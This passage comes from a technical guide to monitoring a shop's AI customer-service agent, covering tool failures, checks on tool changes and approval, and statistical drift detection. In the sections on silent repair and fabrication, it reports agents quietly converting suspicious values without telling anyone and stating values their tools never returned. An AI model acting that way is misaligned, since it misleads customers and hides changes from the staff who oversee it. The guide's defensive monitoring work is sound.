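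A list can also be incomplete. Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, describe an API that returns only the first 1,000 of 10,000 records and an agent that then presents them as the full set. They confirmed 91 silent failures in 15 scientific tools, 52 of them in the API and 25 in the wrapper, the software that connects the API to the agent. They had looked for cases where the documentation suggested a problem, so these numbers don't show how common such failures are. If the API reports a total, the shop can catch a shortened list by comparing the list's length with that total.

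### What the Model Context Protocol requires

Many agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for discovering and calling tools on outside servers. The software on the agent's side is called the client. Developers download MCP's software kits more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

Under the current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a server can choose to declare an output schema for a tool. If it does, it must return structured results that match the schema. The specification recommends that the client check this, but doesn't require it.

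As Caldeira explains, schemas in the July 2026 version can describe lists and single values as well as objects, and can include conditions. The order-lookup schema could set a maximum price and require a delivery date whenever the status is "delivered". But a schema describes only the response, so it can't be used to check whether the response is about the requested order. It could require at least one order in every list, but correct responses for customers with no orders would then fail validation.

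The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification separates two kinds of error. A protocol error means the request failed, for example because it named an unknown tool. A tool execution error means the tool could not do what the agent asked, for example because a date was in the past. The server reports execution errors inside an ordinary result, with the "isError" field set to true. Clients should pass these errors to the model so that it can correct its call. An official MCP proposal, *1303 input validation errors as tool execution errors*, argued for reporting invalid arguments as execution errors because models can often fix them.

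This helps only if the server detects the error. A server that sends a price in an unexpected unit will not mark it as an error. Model Context Protocol also advises clients to validate results before passing them to the model, set time limits and keep logs. It lets servers attach a modification time to content, which helps show whether the content is current, but this is optional too. The shop still has to write its own checks of results against the request and other sources, and decide what happens when a check fails.

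### Learning the rules from normal responses

An operator doesn't have to write every rule by hand. Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Outcome Monitors*, learned rules from records of normal tool calls. Their software looks for response fields that repeat a value from the request, numbers that are always positive, fields with only a few possible values, and dates that always come in the same order. It also looks for pairs of numbers f and g that satisfy

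g = αf + β,

where α and β are constants. With a 20% tax, for instance, the price including tax is always 1.2 times the price before tax. The software keeps a rule only if it held in every example and there were enough examples.

In a test with injected faults, the learned rules caught 80% of silent errors and wrongly flagged 1.4% of normal responses. An earlier version that checked only schemas caught 55% and wrongly flagged 18%. Detection fell to about 46% on faults that someone had modelled on real incidents without seeing the rule types. The rules caught 25 of 30 faults in structured values but only 6 of 27 in plausible text. They would also miss the lamp's price, because none of the rule types sets an upper limit.

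The learned rules flagged 0.8% of 53,078 recorded responses from public tools, and some of the flagged responses were real errors. At that rate, the shop would get about eight alarms per 1,000 lookups.

### Whether models notice on their own

In *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) gave five models arithmetic problems and a calculator that returned wrong answers. The models often copied the wrong answer, even for problems they could solve without a calculator. A warning that the tool could be wrong raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46% to 81% when it reasoned step by step. When the models only had to accept or reject the calculator's result, GPT-4 was right 92% of the time without a warning. Warnings made the smaller models reject many correct results.

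Noticing an error is harder in the middle of a task. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested six Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen models on multi-step tasks, with one fault introduced into each task. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91% of runs when the tool reported an error, but in only 59% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 27% of runs where the call had succeeded, so some of the 59% may not reflect real detection.

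When Kraishan instructed two of the models to check every result, the share of wrong values they noticed barely changed, from 61% to 60%. Models that reasoned at length before acting noticed about nine percentage points fewer faults than their ordinary counterparts.

Newer models have the same weakness on tasks similar to the shop's. *RITE* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on e-commerce tasks based on a company's real workflows. Each model continued a task from the same recorded point, where the latest value was correct, wrong but plausible, or replaced by an obvious failure.

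| Value at that point | Models noticed a problem | Models completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | – | 72% to 83% |
| Plausible but wrong | 21% to 34% | 28% to 40% |
| Obvious failure | 47% to 59% | 51% to 56% |

These noticing rates are lower than Kraishan's partly because a model had to both identify the problem and act on it. Wrong categories did more harm than wrong numbers. When a category was too broad or too narrow, the models completed only 14% of tasks. A wrong order status may therefore be more dangerous for the shop than an absurd price, because "delivered" doesn't look odd by itself.

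Zhang and colleagues also had three models question each tool result before using it. The models noticed more errors and went back to the source more often, but they completed few additional tasks, and Claude Opus 4.8 completed no more than before.

Since models handle errors much better when they are told about them, the shop's software should turn a failed check into an explicit error message. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) studied models that state values their tools never returned, and found that almost all the variation in this behaviour depended on whether the tool had signalled its failure. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) cites an earlier finding that an explicit error flag stopped such fabrication with API tools. An error message won't always be enough, though, as the models in *RITE* still failed almost half of the tasks with an obvious failure.

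### Off-the-shelf guardrail models

A guardrail model is a separate model that checks an agent's inputs, outputs or actions. In *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, Mozilla.ai tested two small guardrail models, FlowJudge and GLIDER, on 13,054 function calls from a public dataset. The models had to decide whether each call named an existing tool, included enough parameters and suited the user's request.

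GLIDER had an F1 score of 0.38. FlowJudge scored 0.09 without examples and 0.50 with three. Agreement between repeated FlowJudge runs was only about 0.26, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In three runs on the same correct call, FlowJudge gave full marks once and a lower score twice. One of the lower scores was for missing parameters that the accompanying explanation had listed as present.

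Neither model was designed for this job, and newer ones may do better. The test also covered the calls an agent makes, not the responses it gets, so it is only indirect evidence about using a model to judge whether a response is plausible. But ordinary code can consistently check whether a tool exists and whether a call has its required parameters, so the shop should use a model only for questions that code can't answer.

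### After a failed check

**Retrying** suits timeouts and other temporary faults. Repeating an order lookup is safe, but a refund may have gone through before the connection failed, so the software should check for the payment before trying again. In *RITE*, after getting a wrong value, models called its source again in 147 runs and got the correct value in 87, almost always on the first retry. But *RITE* set up the test so that the original source was correct. Retrying won't help if an API has switched to cents, because it will return 4999 every time.

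**Repairing the call** works when the error message says what to change, such as the format of a date. Caldeira recommends limiting the number of attempts and never repeating an identical failed call. He also separates invalid arguments, which an agent can fix, from business decisions it should accept, such as a refused transfer. The agent should take missing values from the customer or a trusted record. It must not make up an order number, even one that passes the schema.

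**Using another source** helps when the tool is faulty. Panthi and Abdelfattah attached a warning to suspicious results and listed other tools the agent could use. Across four models, the share of tasks completed rose from 11% to 28%. Without the list of tools, the warning made no measurable difference. In a retail test, one model completed 20 of 50 tasks, up from 6, when it was warned about impossible order statuses, but warnings about totals that didn't add up made no difference.

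These warnings didn't block any of the agent's actions. The agent made no further tool calls after 4% of them and retried the same tool after 14%. For refunds, the shop should also block the payment until the check passes.

**Stopping** is right when no reliable source can settle the matter. *AgentAbstain*, by Liu and colleagues, doesn't score an agent as having stopped if it works around a failed tool and presents the result as complete. If two sources disagree, the agent has to say so. The shop's agent could tell the customer that it can't confirm the price, then pass the case and both amounts to a person.

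### How a silent repair hides a real change

Software can also repair the response. Suppose an update makes the order API return all prices in cents, and a developer responds to the alarms by having the software divide every price above 1,000 by 100. The lamp's 4999 correctly becomes $49.99, and the alarms stop. But the light bulb's 120 is below 1,000, so it stays unchanged and the agent may refund $120 for a $1.20 bulb. If the API later goes back to dollars and the shop starts selling a $1,200 sofa, the same rule will change its price to $12.

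The agent can also hide the change by guessing that 4999 means cents and refunding $49.99 without comment. The customer gets the right amount, but nobody at the shop learns that the API has changed. Kraishan saw some agents smooth over inconsistent values like this in their reports to the user.

The shop can avoid this by storing the original value next to the repaired one and counting repairs for each tool. A single repair may be a glitch, but if every lamp needs one from Tuesday morning on, the API has probably changed. The software should then hold all refunds that depend on the API's prices, including those that passed the limit check, until someone confirms the unit.

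## Detecting changes in the tools themselves

Checks on individual responses can catch an order API that has switched from dollars to cents, but only after the switch has reached a real customer's case. The shop can notice some changes earlier by comparing its current tools with the versions it tested. The model receives a definition of each tool, which consists of a name, a description and an input schema listing the arguments a call may contain. Separate code carries out the call, and either the definition or the code can change without the other.

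The table gives three changes to the refund tool and the checks that would detect them.

| Change | Example | Testing old calls against the new schema | Comparing definitions | Running known test calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The definition changes and old calls break | The required field "amount" becomes "refund_amount" | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| The definition changes, old calls still work, and the tool can do more | A new optional field names the account that receives the money | Missed | Detected | Missed, because no test call uses the field |
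| Behaviour changes behind an identical definition | A call without an amount used to refund one item and now refunds the whole order | Missed | Missed | Detected if a test call omits the amount |

Tools change often, but some change much more than others. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, examined all 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry. Of the 8,900 with more than one published version, 51% had changed their description, software packages or network address. These changed servers make up about a fifth of the registry. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) reports that three quarters of the entries it followed never changed in 89 days, while the most active twentieth accounted for three fifths of all changes.

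Kraishan also found 370 servers that had moved to a different host under the same registered name. Most were probably routine moves, but neither the registry nor an installed client can distinguish a routine move from a takeover. The registry doesn't store tool definitions, so an operator has to keep its own copies. According to *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026), the most common changes in downloadable packages were new descriptions and added tools, while hosted servers more often changed the parameters of existing tools.

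### When to ask for approval again

Someone at the shop approves each tool before the agent can use it. The software can ask for approval again after any change to a tool's definition, only after changes that break old calls, or only after changes that give the agent new powers.

*SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) gives an example from Desktop Commander, a server that lets an agent run commands on a computer. In version 0.1.34, its command tool accepted a command and a time limit. In version 0.1.35, the agent could also choose the shell, the program that interprets the command. Every old call still worked, so a check only for broken calls would accept the update. But an operator may have written its list of safe commands for one shell, and the same command can do something different in another.

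Let [S] be the set of calls that the old schema accepts and [S′] the set that the new one accepts. Old calls keep working if

[S] ⊆ [S′].

The SchemaCaps rule checks for inclusion in the other direction. It accepts an update without asking only if

π_K[S′] ⊆ π_K[S],

where K is the set of arguments that matter and π_K[S] is the set of values they can take in calls that S accepts. An omitted argument counts as having its default value, so a changed default also leads to a request for approval. Unless the operator says otherwise, K includes every argument. An update that only removes options passes silently, even if it breaks old calls, because the agent can't do anything new.

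Ameur and colleagues tried the rules on 604 releases of 39 public MCP servers, published between January 2025 and September 2026. They found 1,197 changes to a tool's input schema from one release to the next. Old calls still worked after 580 of these changes, and 412 of the 580 widened what a call could contain. Some widenings are harmless, such as a new argument for the number of results. The researchers judged the arguments by hand and confirmed at least 76 changes that added or widened an argument with real authority, such as a destination for data. Most of the confirmed changes came from a few servers, so the pilot doesn't show how common such changes are elsewhere.

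| Rule | Requests for renewed approval | Widening changes accepted silently |
|---|---|---|
| Ask after any change, including to the description | 2,004 | 0 |
| Ask after any change to the input schema | 1,197 | 0 |
| Ask only when old calls break | 617 | 412 |
| SchemaCaps, with every argument in K | 645 | 0 |

These figures exclude 907 newly added tools, which trigger a request under every rule. SchemaCaps needed only 28 more requests than the rule that looks for broken calls. A version that judges an argument's importance by its name would have made only 413 requests, but it recognized at most 60% of the arguments that the researchers considered important.

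SchemaCaps saves many of its requests by ignoring descriptions, which can be risky. In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) altered the information that agents work from. For one model, Hunyuan-3-High, replacing a tool's description with a false one lowered the success rate by 21 percentage points, about four times as much as removing a tool or adding one that didn't exist. The ratio is uncertain because each group had only about 20 edits and the tasks differed between groups. But a larger effect from false descriptions is plausible, because a call based on one may still run without an error message. The researchers also read 30 runs in which another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, failed only after such alterations, not all of them to tools. In 27 of these runs, the model never remarked that anything might be wrong.

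An operator with only a few tools can reasonably ask for approval after any change, including a change to a description. For the official servers in the SchemaCaps pilot, this rule led to 109 requests over 337 updates, about one for every three. SchemaCaps is more useful to an operator with hundreds of tools, whose staff might otherwise start approving changes without reading them. Even its 645 requests might lead staff to do this, and Ameur and colleagues did not measure how many of the requests users would find unnecessary.

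### What existing software does

An operator can't assume that its agent software applies any of these rules. Ameur and colleagues surveyed eight MCP products in September 2026. They ran four of them with a test server that changed a file-reading tool in the middle of a session, and relied on source code or documentation for the other four. The server removed a restriction on which files the tool could read and added a web address to which the tool could send data, but kept the tool's name and description.

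None of the six products whose behavior was clear asked for renewed approval when an approved tool gained new options. The official TypeScript and Python kits for building MCP software sent calls that used the new options without asking. Vercel's kit did the same by default, although it has an optional check that reports any change. The editor VS Code identifies an approved tool by its name, so approval carries over to the changed tool. Claude Code's documentation also describes permissions that depend on tool names. The scanner mcp-scan compared only tool descriptions and gave no warning. The documentation for Claude Desktop and Cursor didn't make clear whether they would ask again.

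### Checking each call against a contract

Approval happens once per version, but software can also check every call against a tool contract, a stored statement of the tool's approved inputs and effects. *ToolContractGate* (Gupta, 2026) describes a program that does this with ten checks. Six cover whether a contract exists, whether the stored API description is still the approved file, and the version, tool name, caller's permissions and input schema. The other four compare the call's declared side effects, need for confirmation, size and audit level with the contract. If the contract is read-only and the call declares a write, the program signals the agent's software to block the call.

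Gupta tested the program on 35 unsafe and 10 safe calls. It flagged all the unsafe calls, blocking 29, holding three for review and warning about the other three. It accepted all the safe ones. Checking the schema alone caught only eight of the unsafe calls.

This is good evidence that a schema check is not enough, but we can't infer much about real error rates from it. Gupta wrote the unsafe calls to fail particular checks, so the perfect score mainly shows that the program works as designed. Even with no false alarms in ten safe calls, the true false alarm rate could be as high as about 26%.

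The program also relies on the declarations that come with a call or tool. If a read-only tool starts to write records but its declarations stay the same, its calls pass every check. The program compares the stored API description with the approved version only at startup, so it misses later edits until someone restarts it.

### Calls that change meaning

A tool can also change between the moment the model writes a call and the moment the call runs. Kim and Kang (2026), in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, call this schema-epoch drift. Their main example is GitHub's MCP server, where version 1.4.0 makes new code repositories private by default and version 1.3.0 makes them public. A model that has read the definition from version 1.4.0 can correctly leave out the privacy setting when it needs to create a private repository. But if the operator goes back to version 1.3.0 while the call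 is waiting for approval, the same call creates a public repository.

The definitions of the two GitHub versions differ, so software could detect the change by comparing them again just before the call runs. This wouldn't work for two other tools in the study, because each tool's definitions were the same across versions in every relevant respect. One was DBHub, a database tool. In its read-only mode, version 0.22.2 let a certain call change the database, while version 0.22.6 rejected the same call. The other was a tool for the version-control program Git. Its older version wrongly treated an argument as a command option and created a file, while its newer version rejected the call.

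Kim and Kang also tested calls waiting for approval with a hosted model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The model wrote calls that relied on a tool's default recipient, and an update changed that default before anyone approved the calls. All 12 went to the new recipient. The shop faces the same risk if a large refund waits overnight for a manager's approval.

Their remedy, formation-consistent dispatch, ties each call to the tool version the model saw when it wrote the call. The software stores the call with that version's definition and identity. When the call runs, a gateway sends it to that version. If the operator has retired the version, the gateway can use one replacement, but only if two conditions held when the model wrote the call. The stored record must already have named the replacement, and an analysis of the replacement's source code must have shown that this call would stay within its approved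 effects. Otherwise the agent has to write a new call and get it approved.

The analysis is per call because a new version can be safe for one call and unsafe for another. For example, a call that explicitly asks for a private repository gets one from both GitHub versions. To test this, Kim and Kang retired version 1.4.0 while approved calls were waiting and offered version 1.3.0 as the replacement. The table shows how many calls went through under each policy.

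| Policy for waiting calls | Calls that asked for a private repository | Calls that left the field out |
|---|---|---|
| Run only on the original version | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Block all of them | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Allow all of them | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3, all public |
| Formation-consistent dispatch | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Three repeats are enough to show the mechanism, because the tools behave the same way each time. The repeats don't measure how often a new version changes the meaning of a waiting call in practice. On a single machine, the method added less than a millisecond per call.

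The main drawback is the work the analysis requires. Someone has to write and review a profile of each tool that identifies which parts of its source code determine its effects. With profiles for four tools, the analysis handled 29 of 32 releases without adjustment and referred the other three to a person because the code had moved.

The shop can't do this for a payment company's tool, because it doesn't have the source code. It can instead be stricter, discarding any waiting refund when the tool's version changes and having the agent write the call again. It can also require the agent to fill in every field that affects money, so that fewer calls depend on a default.

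### Repeating known test calls

A hosted tool can change without a new version number. To detect this, the operator can record a tool's responses to some test calls when approving the tool, then repeat the calls on a schedule and compare the results. The comparison has to ignore fields that always differ, such as timestamps.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeID*, repeated such calls eleven times over eleven weeks on 59 tools from 16 public MCP servers. They kept the server versions fixed, but the responses of seven tools changed by more than their normal variation. Three were weather tools with ordinary content updates, and one recommended pages from Amazon's cloud documentation. The other three returned differently worded error messages after a reinstall, because the version of a library the server used was not fixed. The researchers found no sign of malice in any of these changes.

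Test calls can raise alarms about changes that don't matter, as with the weather tools. The shop can avoid this by creating test orders whose details never change, so that any difference in the results comes from the tool.

The number of test calls needed depends on how much of the tool's behaviour has changed. If a change affects a share φ of inputs, the probability that at least one of m random test calls will reveal it is

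1 − (1 − φ)^m.

If a change affects 5% of a tool's inputs, ten calls have a 40% chance of revealing it, and 59 calls have a 95% chance. In tests with altered copies of tools, Chen and colleagues found that an exact comparison accepted the wrong copy 15% of the time with eight calls, 0.6% of the time with 32, and never with 64. These rates are averages over eight tools whose stored test calls could reveal the alteration.

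For two other tools, no number of calls from the stored set helped. One of them worked on data objects that a user had to create first, and the test calls queried an object without first creating it. The shop should therefore choose test calls that cover each default and each rule it relies on.

Chen and colleagues also gave an agent 16 tasks that used altered tools. The agent received at least one wrong value in 15 tasks without the check and in nine with it. The benchmark scored task success at 100% in both cases, so an operator who watched only that score would have missed the wrong values.

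Test calls have real effects if the tool can write data. The shop can run order lookups on the live system, but it should test refunds in the payment company's sandbox, a separate copy for trials. The sandbox may run a different version from the live tool, so a test passed there is weaker evidence of how the live one behaves.

### Stored instructions that go out of date

Some agents reuse stored skills, which are written procedures for recurring tasks. The shop might have a skill for handling returns that specifies an API address, a version and several fields. When the tool changes, the skill can become wrong even though nobody has edited it.

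In *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation*, Fan, Tian and colleagues (2026) developed a monitor called SkillGuard for this problem. A language model reads the skill and separates the details that the procedure depends on from those that are only mentioned. For example, a version number matters in an installation command but not in a comment. The monitor then checks only the details that matter, which the researchers treat as a contract between the skill and its environment.

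Their test set, DriftBench, has 281 cases in which a skill has gone out of date and 599 in which it hasn't. SkillGuard raised no false alarms on the 599, while a simpler method that checked every address and version had a false alarm rate of 40%. However, in 349 of the 599 cases, either nothing changed or only the formatting did. The other 250 are the better test, because real values changed but the procedure didn't depend on them.

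SkillGuard still missed many outdated skills. It caught 76% with the best of five language models and 24% with the worst. In a live test on 49 real skills, without information about what had changed, it caught 12 of the 22 outdated ones. It also flagged two skills that the researchers had labelled as current but later decided were outdated. An alarm is therefore worth acting on, but the absence of one is weak evidence that a skill is current.

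Details of the failed check also help with repairs. When Fan and colleagues told a model only that a skill was out of date, its repair succeeded 10% of the time. When they told it which detail had failed and where, the rate rose to 78%. A repair counted as a success if the new value had replaced the old one, which doesn't prove that the skill works. In three cases where a service had changed how users log in, none of the repairs succeeded.

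### Repairing calls after an interface change

Software can also repair individual calls. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy, 2026) tested a method that compares each call with the tool's current definition. If the tool's name is missing, the model first chooses again from the available tools. If the call is invalid, the model gets a list of the errors and one chance to correct them.

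The researchers renamed fields, added outdated examples to descriptions, and added tools that looked like the right one. They then measured how often a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters made the correct tool call.

| Test | After the changes | With a plain second attempt | With repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 conversations | 71.7% | 72.7% | 81.3% |
| 200 tasks, mostly single requests | 58.0% | 61.0% | 80.5% |

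The plain second attempts come from separate runs, but the differences are large enough to show that the error messages helped beyond the extra try. Some of the gain comes from correcting mistakes the model made even before the changes. Repair didn't break any correct calls. Stronger models may need repair less, since the changes lowered GPT-4o mini's accuracy only from 86.5% to 84.0%, and repair brought it back to 86.0%.

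In the conversation test, adding a look-alike tool lowered accuracy the most, by 4.7 percentage points. Changing descriptions lowered it by 1.3 points and renaming fields by 0.7. Xu and colleagues found that descriptions mattered most, but they tested different changes. Their descriptions were false, while the conversation test's were only outdated or padded with marketing language, and their added tools often did something unrelated to the task.

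Repair works only when a call is visibly invalid, so it wouldn't help with the GitHub call, which both versions accept. Chattopadhyay and colleagues also warn that repair could hide a malicious tool that someone has added to the list. The shop can let the software repair order lookups as long as it logs every repair. If a refund call needs repair, a person should look at the new definition first.

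### A routine for the shop's agent

The shop can combine these checks in a short routine:

1. When staff approve a tool, the software saves its version, host address and full definition, along with its responses to the test calls. It also saves the versions of the libraries that the shop installs itself.
2. At the start of each session, the software compares every current definition with the saved one. It does so again when a server announces a change and just before each refund. If the refund tool has changed in any way, the software disables it until someone approves the new version.
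3. The software stores the tool version with every refund that waits for approval. If the version has changed by the time a manager approves it, the agent has to write the call again.
4. Every hour, the software looks up a few test orders. One contains a $49.99 lamp and another a $1.20 light bulb, so a switch to cents shows up in both. A third belongs to a different test customer, and the lookup should refuse to return it.
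5. Every day, and after every update, the software issues test refunds in the sandbox, including one that omits each optional field.

If the test runs hourly, the agent can have wrong prices for up to an hour, so the shop still has to compare each price with the payment record before a refund. The test calls will also miss changes that affect only unusual orders, though statistical monitoring of many runs may detect some of these changes. When a test fails because of a legitimate update, staff review the change, update any stored skills that depend on the old behaviour, and save the new responses for later comparisons.

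## Detecting gradual drift after deployment

The shop can detect a changed tool by repeating test calls, but it has to compare groups of runs to detect drift in what customers ask or a gradual decline in how well the agent handles their questions.

Suppose the agent averages six steps per task, with a standard deviation of three, and the average then rises to six and a half. The shop can't detect the rise from a single seven-step task, because such tasks were always common. But the average of n tasks has a standard error of 3/√n. For 20 tasks that is 0.67, so a rise of half a step could easily be chance. For 1,000 tasks it is 0.095, and the same rise is more than five standard errors.

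### What to track

In *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, Xie (2026) writes that drift can begin in the prompts, the model, the tools, the retrieved documents, user feedback or the refusal policy. Xie suggests summarizing each interaction in a score and monitoring the scores over time. The shop could track five quantities.

| Quantity | What the shop records | What a lasting change may mean |
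|---|---|---|
| Topics of requests | The share of conversations about each type of request | New products, new customers or a new season |
| Novelty scores | The average score and the share above the threshold | New kinds of request, or old ones in new words |
| Tool error rates | Failed calls and failed checks per 1,000 calls, for each tool | A changed tool or changed data |
| Steps per task | Tool calls and page actions before the agent finishes | A page that is harder to use, or a model that works differently |
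| Handovers to people | The share of conversations passed to staff | Harder requests or a less capable agent |

The shop also needs a baseline for each quantity, such as 5,000 conversations from weeks in which staff confirmed that the agent worked well.

### Comparing a window with the baseline

A two-sample test estimates whether two sets of data could plausibly come from the same source. For one quantity, such as the novelty score, the shop can use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Let F(x) be the share of baseline scores that are at most x, and G(x) the same share for a recent window. The test uses the largest gap between the two:

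D = max |F(x) − G(x)|, over all x.

With 5,000 baseline conversations and a window of 1,000, a gap of more than about 4.7 percentage points is significant at the 5% level. The test doesn't assume that the scores follow a bell curve, but it does assume that they are independent. The shop should therefore count each customer once, because forty messages from one customer are not forty independent observations. With 100,000 conversations in both the baseline and the window, a gap of 0.6 points is significant, even though a gap that small can be too small to matter.

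A test on embeddings can detect changes that the shop didn't think to measure. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, average the embeddings in the baseline to get a vector g, average those in the recent window to get p, and compute

D = 1 − (g · p) / (‖g‖ ‖p‖).

The result is 0 if the two averages point in the same direction. The embeddings represent an agent's written reasoning, but the same calculation works for customers' messages.

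To set the threshold, they randomly draw two samples from the baseline, one as large as the baseline and one as large as the window, and compute D between them. They repeat this 1,000 times and use the value that only 5% of the results exceed. The sample sizes have to match those in use. In their simulation, with a baseline of 500 runs and a window of 100, about 90% of normal windows exceeded a threshold set by comparing two halves of the baseline. The variance of the difference is proportional to 1/250 + 1/250 = 0.008 for the two halves, but to 1/500 + 1/100 = 0.012 for the real comparison. In a space with many dimensions, the distance between random samples varies little, so this 50% increase in variance puts almost every normal window above the threshold.

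This test assumes that normal windows resemble random draws from the baseline, an assumption that Narayanan and Nagaraj acknowledge may not hold in real use. It also misses changes that don't change the average, such as a rise in two opposite kinds of message. The shop can catch some of these by grouping the embeddings into clusters and comparing how common each cluster is.

Both tests produce false alarms when the shop repeats them. At the 5% level, a daily test has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days without drift, if the days are independent. Testing five quantities a day produces an average of 7.5 false alarms in that time. A stricter level reduces false alarms but makes small drifts harder to detect, because each test uses only the data in its own window, not evidence from earlier days.

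### The cumulative sum rule

Sequential methods are designed for data that keep arriving. One of the simplest is the cumulative sum rule, or CUSUM, which factories have long used to monitor production. It converts each day's value x to a standardized deviation z = (x − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are the baseline's mean and standard deviation. It then updates a running sum:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − k).

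The allowance k is subtracted every day, and the alarm goes off when the sum reaches a limit h.

Suppose the shop normally hands over 5% of conversations, with a daily standard deviation of one percentage point. It chooses an allowance of 0.5 and a limit of 4. A day at 5.8% adds 0.3 to the sum, and a day at 4.6% then brings it back to zero. Now the rate rises to 6% and stays there, a steady shift of 1. No single day looks unusual, but each adds 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the sum reaches 4 on day eight. (Some textbooks require the sum to exceed the limit, which would be day nine.)

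Bourazas (2026) explains in *Statistical Process Control* that a plain sum of deviations wanders further from zero even when nothing has changed. The allowance pulls the sum down on normal days. The floor at zero keeps a long run of good days from pushing the sum below zero, which would delay a later alarm. The best allowance is half the shift that the operator wants to catch. When the alarm goes off, staff can estimate that the shift began the day after the sum was last at zero and examine that day's changes first.

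In practice, the daily values vary around the new level, so the delay varies too. The table shows averages that SAS, a statistics software company, calculated for a rule that detects only rises and has an allowance of 0.5.

| Limit | Days between false alarms | Days to detect a shift of 0.5 | Days to detect a shift of 1 | Days to detect a shift of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39 | 10.0 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
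| 3 | 118 | 17.4 | 6.4 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 335 | 26.7 | 8.4 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 931 | 38.0 | 10.4 | 4.0 |
| 6 | 2,553 | 51.3 | 12.4 | 4.7 |

Raising the limit by one delays the detection of a shift of 1 by about two days but cuts false alarms to roughly a third. The delay is usually worthwhile, though less so for small shifts. The shop also has to add up the false alarms from all its rules. If it applies a limit of 4 to five independent quantities, it will get a false alarm about every 67 days. Watching for falls as well as rises doubles the number of false alarms.

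A simpler rule raises an alarm only when a single day's value is more than three standard deviations from the mean. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, reports that this rule takes an average of 44 days to detect a shift of one standard deviation. A cumulative sum that tracks shifts in both directions, with a limit of 5, takes about 10 days and has fewer false alarms. But the single-day rule is slightly faster for a shift of three standard deviations, at 2.0 days instead of 2.6, so it makes sense to run both. The chapter also recommends restarting the sum at half the limit after a repair. If the repair didn't work, the next alarm comes after about six days instead of ten.

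All these figures assume that the days are independent. In an example from Bourazas, a rule designed for one false alarm every 200 days produces one every 38 days when successive days have a correlation of 0.5. The shop's data are probably somewhat correlated, since one late delivery van can cause complaints for several days.

### How much users' prompts shift

In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) studied natural drift with a framework called LENS. They used the English conversations from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI models from April 2023 to May 2024. They divided the prompts by time, user group and place, and formed 192 pairs of training and test data. They grouped users by how early they had started using the service and how often they used it.

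The researchers fine-tuned three base models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 27 training sets each, which produced 81 models. They compared models in pairs, one trained on the shifted data and one on data that matched the test prompts, and GPT-4o judged which gave the better response. They measured the shift with MAUVE, which compares how often different clusters of embeddings occur in two sets of text. A score near 1 means the sets are alike, and random splits of the prompts scored 0.96.

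| What differed | MAUVE | Shifted model lost | Shifted model won | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

On average, the shifted models lost 73% of comparisons. A response can lose to a slightly better one and still be good enough, so this doesn't mean their accuracy fell by 73%. A win rate of 1% or 2% is surprisingly low for two versions of the same base model, so differences in training or judging may explain part of the gap. The comparisons over time were milder by design, since both models had trained on prompts from the earlier months.

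Both the shift and the losses grew as the time gap between training and test data widened. Across categories, though, the size of the shift was a poor guide to the harm. User groups differed slightly less than time periods by MAUVE, but the shifted models lost twice as often across user groups. Perplexity barely reflected the shifts, perhaps because the base models were pretrained on so much varied text.

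A shop that rents a large general model should expect smaller losses, because that model was not trained on only one group of users. The results are more relevant to small models that the shop fine-tunes itself, such as its scope filter. If the shop starts selling in another country, it should test the filter on messages from the new customers without waiting for a drift alarm.

### Monitoring errors with few human labels

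Since a large shift can be harmless and a small one harmful, the shop also wants to monitor the agent's error rate directly. People can check only a small share of conversations, and a language model that checks the rest will make mistakes of its own. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine the two kinds of label. Their estimate of the error rate is

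H + η(M_u − M_c),

where H is the error rate that people find in the conversations they check, M_c is the rate the model finds in those same conversations, and M_u is the rate it finds in the unchecked ones. The weight η sets how much the estimate relies on the model.

Suppose staff check 100 conversations and find 10 errors. The model finds 7 errors in the same 100 and an 8% error rate in 1,500 others. With η = 1, the estimate is 10% + (8% − 7%) = 11%. If the model tends to overlook errors, it does so in both groups, and the bias cancels out. This works for a model of any quality, as long as staff check a random sample. A better model makes the estimate less noisy. The method adjusts η according to how well the model's earlier labels matched the human ones.

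The monitor calculates a lower bound on the average error rate since monitoring began, and raises an alarm when this bound exceeds an upper bound on the original error rate plus a tolerance. Checking the monitor every day does not raise the probability of a false alarm above the chosen limit, because the lower bound is loose enough to hold across all checks at once with the stated probability. An ordinary confidence interval has that guarantee only for a single check.

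The researchers tested the method with one human label and 15 model-generated labels per step. In one test, a small language model answered questions that became harder from step 200. In the other, an image classifier received increasingly noisy images.

| Test | Average error passed the limit | Alarm with both kinds of label | Alarm with human labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Step 280 | About step 500 | About step 530 |
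| Images | Step 600 | About step 760 | About step 800 |

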